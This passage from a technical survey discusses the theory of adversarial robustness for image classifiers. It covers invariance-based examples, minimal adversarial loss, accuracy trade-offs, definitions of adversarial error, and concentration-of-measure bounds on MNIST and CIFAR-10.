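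The last two columns below show how often two networks agreed with people about the digits whose labels had changed. The adversarially trained network had an ℓ∞ training budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Success in changing people's label | Agreement, undefended network | Agreement, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% |
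| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The percentages for the networks are rough because the automated attack at 0.3 changed the label of only about 20 digits. But every robust network Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the undefended one. When they trained networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and the effect appeared even below 0.1.

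Certificates do not prevent the problem. One network had 87% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, many of which no longer applied to the altered images.

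Even when the minimum adversarial loss is zero, a classifier that reaches it may give labels that people would disagree with. On the MNIST training set, the minimum is still zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. To have zero robust loss on the 100 test digits at this budget, a classifier would have to keep the original label for every altered version, including those that people read as another digit.

If we add the 21 successful examples to the 100 original digits, with the labels people gave them, each one collides with its original. The minimum on the 121 images is then at least 21/121, or 0.17. This bound already holds at a budget of 0.15, because the two images in each pair are at most 0.3 apart. The minimum on MNIST is zero at these budgets only because the dataset contains no such images.

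Tramèr and colleagues also constructed an artificial task where the effect is extreme. In a simplified version, the true class is the sign of the first feature, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. The second feature is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in 99% of examples. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust loss of 1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, so the minimum is at most 1%. But an attacker with any budget above 0.5 can change the true class of every example without changing this classifier's answer. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and still does so after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, though people do not recognise an 8 by counting pixels.

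One reply is to choose a budget too small to change the true class. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is mostly small enough, although some attacked images in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues no longer looked like their original class. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, so some budgets in the literature are clearly too large.

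A small budget only partly helps. On MNIST, networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were still more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above. There may also be no budget that suits all changes to an image. In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any budget large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use the distance to classify any input by its nearest labelled example.

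A different remedy, shifting and rotating the digits during adversarial training, had some success. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Examples that no optimal classifier protects

Robust loss is an average, so it can be low even if some classes have no protection. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 0.1 could mean that the classifier fails on a tenth of the images in every class, or on every image in one class.

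Minimising the average can favour the second outcome. Dai and colleagues describe three examples of different classes, each of which collides with the other two. If one example has at least half the total weight, always predicting its class is optimal. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the minimum loss is 0.4, and a classifier that attains it never gets the other two examples right.

Dai and colleagues also show how to identify examples that no optimal classifier gets right under attack. If an optimal covering in the attacker's problem gives an example more than its own weight, then q = 0 for that example in every optimal solution.

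In the six-point example at ε = 1, one optimal covering puts a weight of 1/6 on each of the edges 0–2, 1–2 and 5–3, and on the isolated point 9. It covers the negative at 2 twice. Replacing the edge 1–2 with 1–3 gives another optimal covering, which covers the negative at 3 twice. Every optimal classifier therefore fails on both negatives, and has a robust accuracy of 100% for the positive class and 33% for the negative class.

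A developer who objects to this can keep the constraints and change the objective to maximising the lower of the two class accuracies. The problem is still a linear program. For the six points, the best solution happens to be the one that minimises cross-entropy (q = 0.6 for the positives, 0.4 for the negatives at 2 and 3, and 1 for the negative at 9). Both classes then have a robust accuracy of 60%, and the overall robust loss rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

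Only a soft classifier can do this. A hard classifier's robust accuracy is at most 33% on one of the classes, whichever conflict-free set of points it gets right. With two classes, hedging never lowers the average 0-1 loss, but it can raise robust accuracy on the class that would otherwise do worse.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The best classifier can change with the budget, so a developer who minimises robust loss may have to accept more errors on unperturbed inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example with two features, ordinary loss rose only from 0.020 to 0.023, but the increase can be much larger. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, discusses an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, matches the sign of the class 70% of the time. The example also has many weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean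 that is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.05. A classifier that averages them is right on more than 99.9999% of unperturbed inputs. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can reverse the sign of every weak mean, which makes this classifier wrong almost every time. The attacker could instead cancel the means exactly, leaving only the strong feature as evidence. The minimal adversarial loss is therefore 0.3, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature attains it.

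No classifier in this example can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the ordinary loss is at most δ, the robust accuracy is at most 7δ/3. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 2.3%. The bound holds because the attacker can give positive examples the weak features of ordinary negatives. Any particular input is then at most 7/3 (0.7/0.3) times as likely to be an attacked positive as an ordinary negative. Answering "positive" is correct if the input is an attacked positive but an error if it is an ordinary negative, so a classifier that makes few ordinary errors can rarely be right under attack. By the same bound, a classifier that reaches the minimum robust loss of 0.3 must have an ordinary loss of at least 0.3.

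The minimum does limit how much ordinary accuracy an optimally robust classifier can give up. The attacker can always leave an input alone, so a classifier's ordinary loss is never higher than its robust loss. A classifier that attains R* therefore has an ordinary loss of at most R*. If the minimum is zero, perfect robustness at that budget does not require giving up any ordinary accuracy on the same data. Optimal robustness also doesn't require giving up ordinary accuracy for Gaussian classes when the attacker's norm matches the covariance, even if the minimum is above zero.

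Robust networks lose accuracy even at budgets where the sample minimum is zero. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) took 5% error as typical of the best ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10. They compared this with an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues, which had 12.7% error on unperturbed images. Collisions between training images do not explain this difference at a budget of 8/255.

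### Three definitions of an adversarial error

Some lower bounds on adversarial loss define an error differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions, which differ in what they compare with the classifier's answer on the changed input.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true class is the sign of the input, and ε = 0.1. The table gives the adversarial loss of the true rule and of a classifier that always predicts "positive".

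| An error is an answer that differs from | True rule | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answer on the original input | 0.10 | 0 |
| The true class of the original input | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The true class of the changed input | 0 | 0.55 |

The middle row shows robust loss as used so far. Even the true rule fails there on inputs within 0.1 of zero, because the attacker can move them across the boundary. In the last row those answers are correct, since the input's true class has changed too. The constant classifier does worse in the last row than in the middle one, because the attacker can move an input from slightly above zero to below it, where "positive" is wrong.

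The three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every original input and no change within the budget alters the true class. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the last definition for general use because it guarantees that the classifier has misclassified the changed input. It is also the only one of the three that counts invariance-based examples as errors.

With this definition, however, the minimum loss over all classifiers is zero at every budget, because the true rule never makes an error. Researchers who want a lower bound above zero must therefore assume that the classifier already makes some errors without an attacker.

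### Concentration of measure

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If errors depend on the true class of the changed input, an attacker succeeds whenever the original input is within ε of E. The adversarial loss is therefore the probability of E after enlarging it by ε in every direction. If the classifier has an ordinary loss of α, its adversarial loss is at least

h(α, ε) = the smallest probability, after enlargement by ε, of any set with probability at least α

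In many high-dimensional distributions, every set of moderate probability is close to most of the points outside it. This property, called concentration of measure, makes h rise quickly with ε.

For a standard Gaussian distribution in any number of dimensions, there is an exact formula for h under ℓ2 attacks. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, cite, the set that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with probability 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Enlarging it by 2 moves its boundary to 0.33, and the probability beyond that point is 37%. In general,

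h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A classifier with a 1% ordinary error rate therefore has an adversarial loss of at least 9% at ε = 1, 37% at ε = 2 and 75% at ε = 3. With 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical point is about 55 from the centre, so a change of size 2 is less than 4% of its length.

Diochnos and colleagues derived similar bounds for random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, an attacker can raise its loss to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits and to 99% by changing about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means changing about 117 and 234 bits, respectively.

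Dohmatob proved a bound for a broader family of distributions. His theorem requires each class to satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far one has to move probability to turn the class's distribution into another one, given a standard measure of how different the two are. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it, and so do the results of transforming such distributions by a Lipschitz function. If the class has a noise level σ and the classifier's ordinary error rate on it is α, then for ℓ2 attacks

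robust accuracy ≤ exp( −(ε − ε₀)² / 2σ² ), where ε₀ = σ√(2 log(1/α))

for budgets of at least ε₀. With σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%, ε₀ is 3.03. At ε = 5, robust accuracy on the class can be at most about 15%. The price of the greater generality is a weaker bound. For a standard Gaussian, the exact formula gives a maximum of 0.4% at ε = 5, and already rules out a robust accuracy above 25% at ε = 3, where Dohmatob's bound does not yet apply.

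### Concentration in image data

Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, so these theorems do not show how quickly a set of errors grows under that distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to measure this growth. They searched for a set that contained a given share of the images and gained as few additional images as possible when enlarged. For ℓ∞ attacks, they grouped the images in the densest regions into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 attacks, they used a union of balls as the error set.

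The table compares some of the sets they found with trained networks. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Data and budget | Error set | Error set, enlarged | Network, ordinary loss | Network, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35 | 8.28 | 1.20 | 10.70 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22 | 29.21 | 12.70 | 52.96 |

Concentration alone does not explain the network's robust loss on CIFAR-10. A set of errors with an ordinary loss similar to the network's grows to only 29% after enlargement, while the network's robust loss is 53%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that more robust classifiers may be possible, though they did not show that any learning algorithm could produce a classifier with these errors.

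On MNIST under ℓ∞, they took the small difference between 8.28% and 10.70% as a sign that the network was close to the limit. This conclusion is less secure, because finding a set that grows to 8.28% shows only that the limit is no higher than about 8.28%, and another set might grow less. They proved that their estimates converge to the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the sets increase together, but the proof does not show how close the estimates are for a fixed dataset.

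Later results show that such estimates can change considerably. In 2019, the best set found for CIFAR-10 had an ordinary loss of about 6% and an adversarial loss of 18% at 8/255. Later work, such as *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), introduced other ways to search for these sets. By 2021, Zhang and Evans reported that concentration allowed a robust accuracy of about 90% with an ordinary loss of 8%, which means an adversarial loss of only about 10%.

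Zhang and Evans also pointed out that concentration does not depend on the labels, so reassigning the classes of all the images at random would not change h. They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian classes, where the set that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one class, away from the boundary between the two. A classifier with these errors would misclassify some of the easiest inputs while correctly classifying the difficult ones near the boundary, which is not how trained classifiers behave.

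They therefore considered only sets of errors where the labels are doubtful. Their label uncertainty for an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If 60% of people call an image a cat, 40% call it a dog, and the dataset labels it "cat", its label uncertainty is 0.8. Zhang and Evans calculated label uncertainty from the human labels in CIFAR-10H. The average was below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that robust networks got wrong. When they required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, the estimated maximum robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, and the best results since then are still below 82%.

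The 82% limit applies only to classifiers with an ordinary loss of at least 8% and errors at least as ambiguous as those of existing networks. Both conditions are based on the networks of the time, so a better network might not meet them. The search for the best set was also heuristic, so the true limit could be higher even under these conditions.

Zhang and Evans suggested letting classifiers abstain on ambiguous images. When one robust network abstained on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all the images to 60.4% on the rest. The highest possible figure was 60.7%, if the network had been wrong on every image it skipped. So it had failed on most of the skipped images, but they accounted for only a small part of its robust loss.

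### Concentration bounds and the minimum

Dai and colleagues call the bounds of Dohmatob and of Mahloujifar and colleagues "not comparable" with their own because those bounds use a different loss. This is true of Mahloujifar and colleagues, who compare the classifier's answer with the true class of the changed input. But Dohmatob compares it with the class of the original input, as in ordinary robust loss. His bound differs from minimal adversarial loss because it depends on how many errors the classifier makes without an attacker.

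Bhagoji and colleagues count minimal adversarial loss's independence from ordinary errors as an advantage. It can be above zero even if some classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, whereas a concentration bound is zero for such a classifier.

Concentration bounds can be informative even when the minimal adversarial loss is not. Suppose two equally likely classes have standard Gaussian distributions whose means are 20 apart, and let ε = 2 in the ℓ2 norm. The minimal adversarial loss is almost zero. But by the isoperimetric inequality, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1% on each class has a robust loss of at least 37%. Reducing the robust loss to 1% on each class would require an ordinary error rate of at most about 1 in 130,000.

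With such data, a classifier could have 99% ordinary accuracy and still be far from robust, even though the minimal adversarial loss is zero. It is unclear whether the same is true of photographs, or to what extent. The sets of errors that researchers have found in CIFAR-10 grow much more slowly than in a Gaussian distribution, but trained networks need not have errors of that kind.
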